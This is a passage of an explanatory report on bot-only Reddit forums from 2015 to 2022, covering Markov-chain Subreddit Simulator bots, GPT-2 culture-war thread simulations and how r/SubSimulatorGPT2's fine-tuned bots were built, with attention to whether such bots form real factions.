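# Bot-only forums before 2023: SubSimulatorGPT2, its forerunners and its successors

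## What a bot-only forum is and how a bot learns a community's voice

A bot-only forum is a discussion site, or a section of one, where programs write all or nearly all of the posts and people mainly watch. Between 2015 and 2022, hobbyists and a few researchers built several, most of them on Reddit or modelled on it. Bots in the earliest one strung words together using counts of which words tended to follow which. Most later forums used language models, neural networks that predict the next piece of a text from the text before it. The best known, r/SubSimulatorGPT2, opened in 2019, and each of its bots imitated the voice of a single Reddit community.

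Most of these forums were jokes, or close to it, but they have become more useful now that people claim AI agents left to talk among themselves form factions. Such claims have been made about Moltbook, a network for AI agents that *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) compares with Reddit. In the older forums, a person picked the text that each bot imitates, so an observer can usually tell where the bot got its group identity. That makes these forums useful for working out what evidence a claim about factions needs.

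### Reddit and its ready-sorted text

Reddit opened in 2005 and consists of subreddits, which are boards for single topics. Their names begin with "r/", and any registered user can start one. A thread begins with a submission, which may be a link, a picture or text. Other users comment on it and reply to each other's comments, so threads branch. Readers vote submissions and comments up or down. Popular submissions rise towards the top of their subreddit and sometimes reach the front page of the whole site, and a user's votes add up to a score called "karma" (Long, Vines and colleagues, 2017, *Could You Define That in Bot Terms?*). Volunteer moderators run each subreddit and have wide discretion over its rules. The regulars of a subreddit tend to develop a shared vocabulary and a set of stock opinions, and often a shared dislike of some other group, sometimes a neighbouring subreddit.

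Reddit's users already sort their posts by community, which helps anyone building bots that talk like groups. Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues (2020), in *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset*, released an archive of about 652 million submissions and 5.6 billion comments from some 2.9 million subreddits, covering June 2005 to April 2019. Every record includes the name of its subreddit, and every comment also includes the identifier of its "parent", the submission or comment it answers. A developer can therefore extract both a community's text and its pairs of remark and reply.

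Twitter does not sort posts by community as neatly as Reddit does. To collect tweets by committed Democrats and Republicans for *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) had to guess each user's party from the politicians the user followed. Democrats were users who followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republicans, and Republicans were users who followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democrats. This gave 182,788 Democrats and 72,186 Republicans out of more than a million users. On Reddit, the subreddit itself serves as the label, but an imprecise one. Outsiders also comment in a subreddit to argue, so a bot trained on all its comments learns a little from the community's critics too.

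Reddit users were also used to bots. The site had an open programming interface through which programs could read and post, and people wrote bots to help moderators, to summarise long posts, or (in one case) to rewrite a comment in the supposed style of a twelve-year-old. Long and colleagues went through 2,284 submissions to three subreddits about bots and classified 278 of the bots people had requested or made as play and humour. A hobbyist could easily try out an odd idea. This ease lasted for roughly the period covered here, since Reddit announced in April 2023 that it would start charging for the interface.

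### How a language model predicts text

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) write this as P(w | context), the probability of word w given the words before it, although the units are strictly tokens, which may be pieces of words. Their example begins "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The program draws a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes the probabilities again. If it draws "all", the probability of "the" becomes 0.77. The program repeats these steps until the text is long enough. A language-model bot writes all its forum posts this way, and because the draw is random, the same bot can answer the same comment in quite different ways.

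The odds come from training. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with the line "Mary had a little lamb". The model gets only "Mary" and guesses the next word. The training program compares the guess with the actual next word, "had", and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters or weights, to make "had" more likely. It then moves on to "Mary had", and so on through an enormous amount of text.

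This first, general round of training is called pre-training, and it produces a base model. A base model has learned grammar, many facts and the styles of different kinds of writing. It does not reliably follow instructions, and its output reflects the text it was trained on, including hate speech.

GPT-2 was the base model behind r/SubSimulatorGPT2. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company trained the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 8 million web pages. To find pages of decent quality, it used only those linked in Reddit posts with at least 3 karma. Reddit's voters had therefore helped choose GPT-2's training data before anyone trained it on a particular subreddit, though learning from the linked pages is different from learning how Redditors talk.

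### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning repeats the same loop of guess, check and update on a much smaller body of text, starting from the pre-trained weights. If that text comes from one community, the model's predictions shift towards what its members would write. For CommunityLM, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the smallest GPT-2 on 4.76 million Republican tweets and another on as many Democratic ones. They gave both models the words "Dr. Fauci is a", referring to Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known adviser on Covid-19. The Republican model's most likely next words were "liar" (2.96%), "joke" (2.67%) and "hero" (2.13%). The Democratic model's most likely next word was "hero", at 10.36%.

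Jiang and colleagues also tested what pre-training contributes. The models had to predict whether Republicans or Democrats rated each of 30 people and groups in a national survey more warmly. With the best of four prompt wordings, the fine-tuned models got 97.3% right on average. Models of the same size trained only on the tweets got 90.7% at best. They suggest that pre-training had supplied general knowledge about the people named. That is plausible, but the gap comes to only about two of the 30 items. Searching the tweets for each name and averaging how positive those tweets were gave 93.3%, so most of the opinion was already in the tweets and the model restated it in new sentences.

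Jiang and colleagues checked the tweets that their models generated from one of the prompts, and about 65% of the Republican model's and 70% of the Democratic model's appeared in the training data. They had run ten passes over the tweets and advise others to run fewer. Too much fine-tuning can also make a model ignore its prompt. *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models* (2023) reports that a model somewhat like GPT-2, fine-tuned on several online communities, tended to do this after more than two passes and keep to the niche themes of its training text. Both faults make the bots on a bot-only forum seem better than they are. A bot that copies a real member's post will sound like a member, and a bot stuck on its community's pet subject will look like a zealot even though the comment it is answering has not affected its reply.

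Fine-tuning teaches a bot a community's opinions as well as its slang. For OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned GPT-2 on four sets of extremist writing. They concluded that it picked up the nuances of an ideology "relatively quickly", though they could measure ideology only by proxy. Later researchers pursued this effect deliberately. *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) describes training one model per community to capture the group's "unique collective mindset". "Mindset" seems to me too strong a word for a set of probabilities, and "collective" is more informative. A bot fine-tuned on a whole subreddit imitates the crowd, including its disagreements, and may well take opposite sides in two comments on the same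 day.

### What a prompt does

A prompt is the text a model is given to continue. OpenAI called GPT-2 "chameleon-like" because it took on the style and content of its prompt. On r/SubSimulatorGPT2, the prompt was the comment the bot was answering (Diwan, Chakravorty and Shafiq, 2021, *Fingerprinting Fine-tuned Language Models in the Wild*). Each comment therefore reflected both the bot's home subreddit, through the model's weights, and the thread, through the prompt.

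These influences last for very different lengths of time. Jurafsky and Martin stress that a prompt changes only the context, not the weights. Posting a comment doesn't change the model behind a bot of this kind. If the bot insulted another bot this morning, no trace of the insult remains this afternoon unless somebody puts the morning's thread into the prompt.

### Sounding like a group, quarrelling like one, acting as one

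A bot can seem to belong to a group for three reasons. It may carry group markers, which are the vocabulary, style, stock opinions and named opponents by which people recognise a community. It may reproduce the community's quarrels by abusing its usual opponents. Or it may belong to a faction, a group whose members treat one another differently from outsiders and act together over time. Readers of a lively thread easily infer a faction from the markers and the abuse.

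Bots can imitate a community's hostility in one thread and drop it in the next. Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes three bots on a subreddit for city cyclists and three on a subreddit for car owners, then lets them post together. A car bot writes, "They took another lane on Mill Road, hope the lycra crowd is happy." A cyclist bot replies, "Found the cager", using cyclists' slang for a driver, and another cyclist bot adds, "Every time. They can't help themselves." The thread reads like an argument between two hostile groups. An hour later the same car bot asks how to free a rusted wheel nut, and the cyclist bot that insulted it recommends penetrating oil and wishes it luck.

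The cyclist bot worked correctly. In the cyclists' text, a complaint about bike lanes makes an insult likely, and a question about a wheel nut makes advice likely. The bot was responding to the sentence, so it would have given the same insult to another cyclist bot whose sentence happened to sound like a driver's.

To form a faction, the cyclist bots would also have to treat the car bots' accounts differently because of whose they were, back one another in threads unrelated to roads, and keep doing so from one week to the next. A prompt that included account names might produce a weak version of this if the names revealed each bot's side, but recognising a name falls short of acting together.

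Group behaviour is inherited when a bot brings markers or hostility from its training text or its instructions. "Cager" is inherited, because cyclists used the word before any of these bots existed. Group behaviour is formed by interaction when markers or alliances arise only because the bots read and answered one another. For example, after some months the cyclist bots might start calling any bad decision "a Mill Road", a phrase found nowhere in either subreddit, and the usage might spread from bot to bot.

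The bots' earlier writing would also have to appear in their later prompts or be used in further training. If each bot is given only the current thread, a new phrase can spread from comment to comment for a while, but it is lost when the thread ends.

Whether a pattern among bots arose from their interaction is a separate question from whether it is a faction. A developer who instructs three bots to support each other in every thread has made a faction, but it is wholly inherited from those instructions. "A Mill Road" would be formed by interaction, but it would only be slang. Someone who reports a home-grown faction among AI agents therefore needs evidence that it is a faction and that it formed through their interaction.

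This report stops at 2022 mainly because the way bots produced new posts from old ones changed after that. Chirper, a social network populated by AI characters, opened in April 2023. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (Li, Yang and Zhao, 2023), which uses data from the site's first months, gives that date, and Boing Boing's *Chirper is a social network for artificial intelligences*, published on 27 April 2023, calls the site brand new. A user writes a description of a character, and a language model then decides what the character posts, whom it follows and what it likes. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) describes short stored summaries of whether an agent's past encounters with another were broadly positive or negative. These summaries make lasting alliances possible, which they hardly were on the earlier forums.

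Inheritance persists on Chirper but is harder to see. Li and colleagues found that 58% of the posts there shared at least one keyword with the account's own description, against 10% for human accounts on Twitter and 33% for older kinds of bot. A cluster of like-minded agents may therefore only show that many users wrote similar descriptions. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) covers 7 million posts by about 32,000 active agents. Of these agents, 4,805 had no written backstory, which gave the researchers a group to compare with the rest.

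## Subreddit Simulator, 2015: word-frequency bots that repeated the week's quarrels

The earliest of these forums was r/SubredditSimulator. Know Your Meme's encyclopedia entry *Subreddit Simulator* traces it to a script that a Reddit employee with the username spladug released on 1 March 2015. The script looked for patterns of word use in Reddit's data and used them to generate random fake posts and comments.

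On 4 June another employee, Deimorz, mentioned the script in a thread on r/modnews, and a user suggested that the staff post some of its output. On 6 June Deimorz opened r/SubredditSimulator, where bots wrote every submission and comment. Each bot took its words from one subreddit and was named after it, so the bot for r/trees was u/trees_ss. By September there were over 250 bots. Four years later the forum inspired r/SubSimulatorGPT2, which replaced the word counts with a language model.

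The Daily Dot's *Behold the recursive weirdness of a subreddit made entirely of bots* (2015) reported that a bot from an approved subset posted a new submission at 58 minutes past every hour, and that every three minutes one of the bots could comment on the newest submission. In June VICE had reported a comment every five minutes, so Deimorz probably sped up the commenting over the summer. Even at the faster rate, a thread collected only about twenty comments before the next submission replaced it.

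People were supposed only to watch. Deimorz used AutoModerator, a moderation bot he had built earlier, to remove anything a human posted, and he sent discussion to a second subreddit, r/SubredditSimMeta. Nearly 70,000 people had subscribed by late August. When he published his code that month, he deliberately left it awkward to set up because he thought such bots could annoy people if they spread to the rest of Reddit. That had just happened with User Simulator, a similar bot that imitated a single person. Any user could summon it into any thread, and The Daily Dot reported that it "ran wild".

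### How a Markov chain writes a sentence

The bots used Markov chains, which pick each word according to how often it followed the previous word or two in the source text. Like a language model, a Markov chain predicts the next word from the preceding ones, but it looks back only that far, and its only data is a table of counts.

Suppose a subreddit's entire output is three sentences. (Redditors call the site's employees "admins".)

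- The admins banned my favourite subreddit.
- The admins ruined my weekend.
- My cat ruined the sofa.

The program reads these once and records which words came directly after each word, and how many times.

| Word | Words that follow it |
|---|---|
| (start of sentence) | the (2), my (1) |
| the | admins (2), sofa (1) |
| admins | banned (1), ruined (1) |
| banned | my (1) |
| ruined | my (1), the (1) |
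| my | favourite (1), weekend (1), cat (1) |
| cat | ruined (1) |
| favourite | subreddit (1) |
| subreddit, weekend, sofa | (end of sentence) |

The program starts each sentence at the top row. Two of the three sentences start with "the", so it has a two in three chance of picking "the". It then has the same chance of picking "admins". The next word might be "banned" or "ruined". If it picks "ruined", it then chooses between "my" and "the", each of which has followed "ruined" once. If it picks "the" and then "sofa", the sentence ends there as "The admins ruined the sofa."

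Nobody wrote that sentence. Posters in the subreddit blamed the cat for the sofa, and the chain replaced the cat with the admins because posters had used the same verb for both. The probabilities of the steps multiply to one in 27, so the chain would produce this accusation fairly often.

Practical generators usually look back further than one word. Deimorz's forum used a free programming library called markovify, according to the notes to User Simulator on GitHub. The documentation of django-markov, a package built on the same library, says it looks back two words by default, though Deimorz may have changed the setting. Looking back two words produces better grammar but needs far more text. With the three sentences above, a two-word chain can only repeat its source, because "admins ruined" is always followed by "my", and "ruined my" by "weekend".

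The library therefore has a rule against copying. By default, according to its documentation on PyPI, an index of Python software, it discards any sentence that shares a run of 15 words with the source, or a run making up 70% of the sentence, and tries again, up to ten times. "The admins ruined the sofa" would pass, since its longest borrowed run is three words out of five. If Deimorz left the rule on, his bots had to splice text together instead of reposting a member's angry sentence whole, as Jiang and colleagues' fine-tuned models often did with tweets.

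Some of the joins are easy to find. The r/MensRights bot once posted that "Feminism has made MRA-related advocacy illegal in many countries way below 2.1", and went on to give 2.1 as the number needed for a stable population. (MRA stands for men's rights activist.) One half must come from a complaint about the law and the other from a complaint about birth rates, and "in many countries" probably belonged to both. Each half is a recognisable opinion of the community, but the whole sentence doesn't mean anything.

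Longer sentences contain more places where the bot joined one phrase to another. One title by the r/CrazyIdeas bot began "Open a pizzeria that only serves food made by two different parasites", then mentioned the solar system, explosions and soda fountains, and ended with burritos delivered by pneumatic tube.

### The quarrel of June 2015

On Wednesday 10 June 2015, four days after the simulator opened, Reddit banned five subreddits for harassment. According to Roberts's *Reddit bans groups over harassment, raising questions of censorship* (2015), they were dedicated to ridiculing gay people, fat people and black people. One of them, r/fatpeoplehate, was for posting pictures of overweight people and laughing at them, according to Griffin's *Reddit bans communities including 'Fat People Hate'* (2015). Reddit's announcement, reproduced in SiliconANGLE's *Reddit hands out its first round of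 bans to “harassing subreddits”* (2015), promised "as little involvement as possible" in users' conversations but made an exception for harassment.

Many users were furious, and by the next day they had opened dozens of replacements with names like "FatPeopleHate2" and pushed them onto the front page, according to SiliconANGLE's *Reddit bans spark a flood of trolls* (2015). They also opened subreddits to attack Ellen Pao, Reddit's interim chief executive, whom many blamed for the new policy. Four days after the ban, the sociology site The Society Pages found one called "Ellen Pao Must Resign", whose more than seven thousand subscribers were still getting its links onto the front page.

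VICE looked at the simulator on one of those mornings, most likely 11 or 12 June, since it reported that the forum had launched that week. It found the forum full of nonsensical posts that shamed fat people and insulted Pao, and one of its screenshots appears to show a bot's post about the banned subreddits. Pao had brought a sex-discrimination case against a former employer, and human users were calling her "Chairman Pao" and pairing the name with Nazi imagery. VICE said the bots were repeating what people were posting all over Reddit.

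That explanation requires very recent source text. VICE described the bots' material as "top links, headlines, and posts" but didn't say how old it was, so its age has to be inferred from the dates. The third screenshot is the best evidence if VICE read it correctly, because people could only complain about Wednesday's bans after they were announced. In that case, at least some of the text was no more than a day or two old. The fat-shaming and the abuse of Pao are weaker evidence, because Reddit had plenty of fat-shaming before the ban and may well have had some abuse of Pao.

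A title from August also suggests that the bots drew on recent posts. The bot for r/circlejerk posted one that began "TIL Robin Williams died a year ago yesterday" (TIL is "today I learned"). Williams died on 11 August 2014. If that phrase came whole from a member's title, the member wrote it on 12 August 2015, 17 days before The Daily Dot quoted the bot's version.

It is less clear that Deimorz kept refreshing the text of his existing bots. He was still adding bots that summer, and one created on 11 June would have started with that week's posts even if he never updated it.

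Either way, fresh text was enough for the bots to repeat a current quarrel, as the invented table shows. If the subreddit had posted only the sentence about the cat, "the" would always be followed by "sofa". After two people complain about the admins, "the" is followed by "admins" two times in three. The program's counts changed because the members' posts changed, not because it learned that admins are people or that anyone is angry with them. If it drew on the most popular posts, as VICE's description suggests, it took in whatever the largest number of users had voted up during the uproar.

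Insults also suit this method well. A chain that looks back a word or two will reproduce a two-word nickname such as "Chairman Pao" intact, while the rest of the sentence makes no sense. A reader who had followed the news could recognise the quarrel from the name and the slur, and would fill in the argument without noticing that the bot's sentence contained none.

SiliconANGLE described the protesters as invading other popular parts of the site, so the source text for bots based on unrelated subreddits may have filled with the same complaints. Several bots could then start abusing Pao on the same morning. To someone watching only the simulator, this would look like a protest spreading from bot to bot, even though each bot had picked it up separately from its own human source.

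VICE's article shows three screenshots and gives no count, so it is thin evidence of how much of the forum took part. If VICE looked the morning after the announcement, the bots had opened only about sixteen threads in between, at one submission an hour. VICE was also describing what was "hot". Human subscribers presumably decided that with their votes, and they would have enjoyed a bot that seemed to have joined the protest. Some of the nastiness at the top of the page may therefore reflect which posts people upvoted.

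By late August The Daily Dot was describing the same forum as a kinder, younger Reddit, less toxic than the real one, even though Deimorz had by then added bots for r/MensRights and r/KotakuInAction, a subreddit tied to the Gamergate campaign against feminism in video games. Nothing suggests that the method had changed in the eleven weeks between the two articles. The most likely explanation for the difference is that people had been posting different things.

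### Whether the bots answered one another

Bots commented under submissions and under each other's comments, which made the forum look like a conversation, but a post almost certainly didn't affect the words of the comment beneath it. In the notes to the code, *SubredditSimulator*, Deimos (2015; Deimorz's name on GitHub) describes the bots as "primarily using markov chains based on the actual posts in other subreddits" and doesn't list the thread as an ingredient. The ordinary markovify command for making a sentence uses only the table and takes no text to respond to. After watching the bots, the Daily Dot also concluded that they "don't really interact with each other" even though they reply to comments.

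This is an inference from Deimorz's description of the program and from how the library works, so a little doubt remains. The word "primarily" allows for something else, and a programmer can force a chain to begin with a chosen word, which might be taken from the post. But none of the accounts of the forum mentions such a step. *The Bots of the Subreddit Simulator* (Bruns, 2023) summarises a conference talk by Daniel Whelan-Shamy and Dominique Carlon, who had interviewed the bots' creators. The creators told them that the forum needed a rule-based system of interaction to work at all. That fits a design in which fixed rules chose which bot commented, when and where, while the table of counts supplied the words.

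Readers still took the bots' comments as replies to one another. Engadget's *This AI-powered subreddit has been simulating the real thing for years* (2019) describes a thread that the r/AdviceAnimals bot opened with "My reaction to my wife forced me to cut warehouse workers' Christmas bonus program". The article confuses the simulator with its GPT-2 successor in places, but this title reads like Markov chain output. The r/atheism bot followed with a rant against Donald Trump, which Engadget took as a defensive response. The r/boardgames bot said it might pass on a good game but added "I'm with you on this", which Engadget took as support, though the remark would sound supportive under any post on the forum. The r/Mexico bot commented in Spanish, as one would expect from its source text.

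The bots didn't read the posts they replied to, remember earlier exchanges or treat one account differently from another, so they couldn't disagree with a post or take sides. They didn't even hold to their own communities' opinions. The r/MensRights bot complained about feminism, but on another occasion it posted that "Most of the anti-feminism on this sub is an echo chamber". A member or visiting critic had presumably written something close to that.

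As far as the evidence shows, all or nearly all the group behaviour on r/SubredditSimulator was therefore inherited. The bots took their text from other subreddits and, it seems, nothing from one another, so a phrase that one bot produced could not pass directly into another bot's posts. People could still have spread it indirectly. Subscribers collected their favourite lines on r/SubredditSimMeta, and if one of them repeated a line in an ordinary subreddit and it became popular there, that subreddit's bot might eventually have picked it up.

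## A simulated "culture war" thread, 2019: one community's arguments from one model

The bots on r/SubredditSimulator could not answer a comment, but a GPT-2 bot can reply to one that it receives as its prompt. In 2019 a Reddit user called disumbrationist fine-tuned GPT-2 on the "culture war" threads, in which readers of the blog Slate Star Codex argued about politics, and used it to generate new threads in the same style. One model wrote the opening posts, the objections and the answers to the objections, without separate bots for the left and the right.

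The experiment very probably took place between February and early June 2019. OpenAI released the smallest GPT-2 model in February, and a programmer called nshepperd wrote the code that let hobbyists fine-tune it, according to Gwern Branwen's tutorial *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry*. By 5 June Engadget was reporting on r/SubSimulatorGPT2, disumbrationist's later forum with bots for many subreddits. None of the commenters on the culture war threads mentioned that forum, though one asked disumbrationist to imitate another subreddit, r/SneerClub, next.

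In *What is this?*, the introduction to r/SubSimulatorGPT2, disumbrationist credits r/SubredditSimulator as the inspiration and doesn't mention the culture war threads, though that experiment could be seen as a prototype of the forum.

### The thread that the model imitated

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, described the history of the real thread in *RIP Culture War Thread* (February 2019). A reader had set up a subreddit, r/slatestarcodex, to discuss the blog. When arguments about Trump, gender and race began to take it over, the moderators confined them to a single thread that everyone else could ignore. The thread grew into its own community, with thousands of comments a week, some from people who had never heard of the blog. Its rules pushed members to understand and persuade one another instead of shouting.

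Critics said neo-Nazis dominated the thread. Alexander replied with his own survey of the blog's readers, in which 51% of its participants placed themselves left of centre and 49% right of centre. Only about 14% were even somewhat favourable to Trump, and 7% identified as alt-right. He also classified ten randomly chosen comments and counted three as liberal, three as conservative and four as neutral.

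The thread could still have leaned to one side, because ten comments is a tiny sample and a survey counts each member once, however much they write. A model trained on the thread would pick up that lean, since a member who posts fifty times a week supplies fifty times as much text as one who posts once. But the thread plainly contained committed people from several camps, and the model trained on all of their comments together.

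Alexander's critics also went after him personally. They posted his real name, wrote to his friends, and in one case called the clinic where he worked, posing as a patient, to try to get him fired. He had what he calls a nervous breakdown and asked the moderators to remove the thread. Nine moderators and other stakeholders voted 5–4 to do so. Several moderators who had wanted to keep the thread then opened a new subreddit for it, r/TheMotte, and within about a week the subreddit's top post had 4,243 comments. The weekly thread was still running seven years later. The standing notice at the top of The Motte's *Culture War Roundup for the week of February 9, 2026* (2026) defines the culture war as controversial issues that "fall along set tribal lines".

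### What the readers recognised

disumbrationist posted sample threads from two versions of the model, one after 20,000 steps of fine-tuning and one after 70,000. In each step the program reads a small batch of text and adjusts the model's weights once. The community's reaction survives in a discussion of 68 comments, one of them by disumbrationist.

Most readers were delighted. One wrote that you don't realise "how trope-riddled a community's language is" until a machine reproduces it. This reader listed habits such as introducing a quotation and then responding to it, attaching links to key phrases, and saying how sure one is of a claim, all of which the fake users had copied. Another noticed that the model even copied members' failure to close the brackets in Wikipedia links.

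Members of this community expect one another to cite sources, and the model imitated their citations, but its links did not lead to real sources. In one thread from the 70,000-step version, a politician named "The Bert Sander" was running a campaign comparable to his father's, though his father was twice his age and "not even a particularly good politician". Those last words were a hyperlink, and a reader joked that GPT-2 had already learned not to make unsubstantiated claims. Another reader regretted that a supposed Slate Star Codex post from 2013, called something like "The hear the bells and the noise", did not exist. A comment about the psychologist Jordan Peterson offered eight numbered links, all apparently to nonexistent articles on the news site Vox.

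Some of the output drew on the community's own rules. The comment policy on Alexander's blog asks that a comment be at least two of true, kind and necessary. The model wrote that moderators sometimes had to allow a comment that wasn't "kind/necessary/true/necessary/BOOBS", a five-part test that one reader called an improvement.

The simulated members also complained about the thread itself, so often that one real member asked, "do we really do this much meta?" They grumbled that discussion of the thread was flooding it. They talked about "people of your own political tribe", and one denounced an "anti-leftist hive" in which "anything considered even mildly offensive must be immediately banned". Another worried about the subreddit being a "Tea Party safe space", a reference to the conservative movement of the early 2010s. These lines resemble the accusations in Alexander's post, though they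 are garbled and not tied to any person.

Not all of this needed fine-tuning, because people all over the web put words in scare quotes and ask each other for evidence, and GPT-2 was trained on a great deal of web text. The comment policy is much better evidence of fine-tuning, since it would have been a tiny part of the pre-training data. So is the model's repeated mention of a "Covington Catholic High School Shooting", which never happened. Students from that school were at the centre of a national row in January 2019, after a confrontation at a march in Washington, and OpenAI had finished collecting GPT-2's training text well before then. The model presumably got the name from members' arguments about the row and combined it with school shootings, the most common kind of news story about American high schools.

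The members were good judges of whether the text sounded like them, but they judged under easy conditions. They knew that a model had written it, and nobody tested them on a mix of real and generated comments. disumbrationist had also picked and tidied the example threads. When a reader asked about a comment that appeared only as "[removed]", the label Reddit shows where a moderator has deleted something, disumbrationist explained that the model had written the label. The model sometimes did this for comments directly under an opening post too, and disumbrationist had filtered those out. Readers then quoted the lines they found funniest, so the surviving lines were selected twice.

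One reader said that the start of the 70,000-step sample looked like real people, and added that the phrasing of the real threads had always seemed weird. Another had trouble following the real thread after reading the simulation. This suggests that the simulation closely matched the real thread's surface style, or perhaps only that the reader was tired.

The discussion offers less evidence about the effect of longer training, because it includes only a few examples. The favourites from the 70,000-step version tended to be nearly plausible, such as the Bert Sander campaign and the complaint about the hive. The one thread that a reader credited to the 20,000-step version, about a dog, was popular for being absurd. Longer training could also have made the output more convincing by leading the model to copy real comments. If each step covered 1,024 tokens, the most GPT-2 can take in at once,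 20,000 steps covered about 20 million tokens and 70,000 steps about 70 million. Depending on how much of the real thread disumbrationist used, that might mean one pass through it or many, and Jiang and colleagues' models copied tweets wholesale after ten passes. Nobody in the discussion reported searching the real thread for the simulated comments.

### One author on every side

A reader who enjoyed a simulated thread about an invented book, *The Myth of "Political Correctness"*, copied out some of the replies. One commenter said a book had been on their Amazon wishlist for a while, another recommended not buying it, and a third wrote, "Yeah, good book."

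The dog thread went the same way. One commenter asked what another meant by "it should have been reported on the internet", and the reply was "I don't think the dog should have been reported on the internet." If the reply came from the commenter being questioned, they had reversed their position since their last comment.

Both comments, as the reader pasted them, carry the mark Reddit puts beside the name of the person who started the thread, so disumbrationist seems to have posted the entire argument from one account. Another reader suggested adding the names of the simulated users, which would have made the threads easier to follow.

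One model wrote both sides of the arguments in the simulated thread. When one comment complained about the hive, the next asked, "How do we even know that?", which a reader called a classic response for this crowd. Members of the real threads often met a sweeping claim with a request for evidence, so fine-tuning made such a request a likely continuation of a sweeping claim. The model produced the complaint by continuing the text above it, then produced the challenge by continuing the complaint, with the same weights both times. The same question would have fit equally well after a claim about a leftist hive.

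Each of Jiang and colleagues' two models leaned toward one party, because that party's supporters had written all the tweets it was trained on. The culture war model had learned the arguments of several camps, and which ones it produced depended heavily on the comment it was answering. The thread regularly alternated between claim and objection, but no separate participants were disagreeing. If disumbrationist had posted the same comments from twenty accounts, the thread would have looked like a community at war, even though one model had written every comment.

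The real thread produced a faction, which the simulated one lacked. The moderators who lost the vote shared a position and knew who else held it. They set up r/TheMotte together and moved a large part of the membership there. The faction formed over the sort of complaint that the model was good at producing. The model could generate a protest against the moderators, and might well have generated a call to leave, but no simulated member could go anywhere, and the next thread would have started without any memory of the protest.

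### Training on the most controversial comments

Another Reddit user, ratroj, also fine-tuned a small GPT-2 on the culture war threads, but tried to isolate the conflict by using only the top five comments from each when sorted by "controversial", a Reddit setting that favours comments with many votes both for and against. A similar idea had appeared in a short story by Alexander, in which programmers train a network to predict which Reddit comments will be controversial and then try its output on themselves, with terrible results. MetaFilter's *Sort By Controversial* (2019), a discussion that opened on 4 February, was about that story. ratroj may or may not have had the story in mind.

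A reader described most of the samples as "vaguely syntactically correct but obvious gibberish". The best-liked passage was about 1,455 students, of whom seven (58%) were boys and six (179%) were male. However, someone believed that one invented address, for an article on a Russian science school, was real.

Gwern Branwen thought the model was overfit, meaning that it had learned the particular comments in its training text instead of how such comments go in general. He blamed a lack of data, since there weren't many culture war threads, five comments from each was very little, and ratroj had said that many of those were deleted or empty. Alexander had put the thread's life at three years, which at five comments a week comes to about 780 comments, or roughly 1.5 megabytes even at 2,000 characters each. Branwen's own poetry model, which wrote decent verse, had trained on 117 megabytes. Alexander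 had drawn the same lesson in Slate Star Codex's *Gwern’s AI-Generated Poetry* (2019), after assuming that GPT-2 could never manage rhyme and metre and then finding that it needed more examples.

The diagnosis of overfitting is likely to be right, though Branwen made it by reading the samples. An overfit model usually repeats its source, whereas people were complaining of nonsense. But an overfit model can also produce nonsense if it starts on one memorised comment and slides into another, much as a Markov chain does. Searching the original threads for the samples would have settled the question. Branwen mentioned a case where such a check had mattered. OpenAI had announced GPT-2 with a sample rant against recycling, and somebody on Twitter said that the model must have memorised it, since the same rant was on Reddit. Branwen found that the Reddit post was dated after OpenAI's announcement.

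He also doubted that more text from the same place would have made the plan work, because the culture war threads were unusual and what split the vote there might not start a fight elsewhere. He suggested using a public archive of Reddit comments with a yes-or-no field for controversy. In r/politics alone, 82,168 comments from February 2019 were marked controversial. He advised ratroj to choose a dozen or more political subreddits from across the spectrum, drop the very short comments, and keep only those with scores above 20 or below −20, reasoning that such comments had either pleased their own side or angered the other.

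Even then the label is loose. Branwen pasted in twenty of the r/politics comments as a demonstration, and besides insults they included a polite question to a Bernie Sanders supporter and a remark that the Senate might represent the states accurately after all. A split vote shows that a comment divided its readers, which even a mild opinion can do in some communities. Another commenter objected that moderators on the big political subreddits would already have deleted most of the interesting material. Someone else asked whether the model could also train on uncontroversial comments as examples of what to avoid. Branwen said this was possible in principle, but the available code could only learn to imitate text, so ratroj would have to find the purest flamebait available.

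## How r/SubSimulatorGPT2 was built

disumbrationist's culture war model had written every side of an argument by itself. For r/SubSimulatorGPT2, disumbrationist fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each of many subreddits and wrote a script that combined their output into threads, with one Reddit account per subreddit. The bots used the version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. OpenAI released it in May 2019, according to Gwern Branwen's tutorial *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry*, and journalists were writing about the forum by 5 June, so disumbrationist had it running within a few weeks.

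The A.V. Club's *Turns out a Reddit filled entirely with bots* credits research scientist Janelle Shane with sharing the forum on Twitter. Her tweet, which Engadget reproduced, described bots that were "sometimes kind to each other, sometimes awful" and kept trying to ban each other's posts. disumbrationist explained the method in enough detail to check how much the bots really interacted.

Diwan and colleagues counted 108 bots between June 2019 and January 2020, and disumbrationist's list later reached 130. disumbrationist chose some subreddits because they had been highly rated on r/SubredditSimulator and others because they seemed interesting or amusing, and also took requests. The forum therefore probably overrepresented communities with loud, recognisable voices and underrepresented those that wrote plainly about mundane subjects. A visitor could easily have come away thinking that Reddit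 is more tribal than it is.

### The training files

For each subreddit, disumbrationist took a selection of comments from Pushshift's archive, usually up to about 500,000, along with the titles, links and text of submissions. Disumbrationist put these into one text file, typically 80 to 120 megabytes. That is roughly 200 characters per comment, so the bots mostly learned from remarks of a sentence or two. Diwan and colleagues write that each bot trained on 500,000 posts and comments, but disumbrationist gives that figure as a rough maximum, and small subreddits presumably supplied less.

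disumbrationist added markers to the training text so that a model could learn how members answer one another as well as how they write. The markers showed where each submission or comment began and ended, and whether it was a submission, a top-level comment (a direct answer to the submission) or a reply to another comment. disumbrationist distinguished top-level comments from replies because the two often differ greatly in length, style and content.

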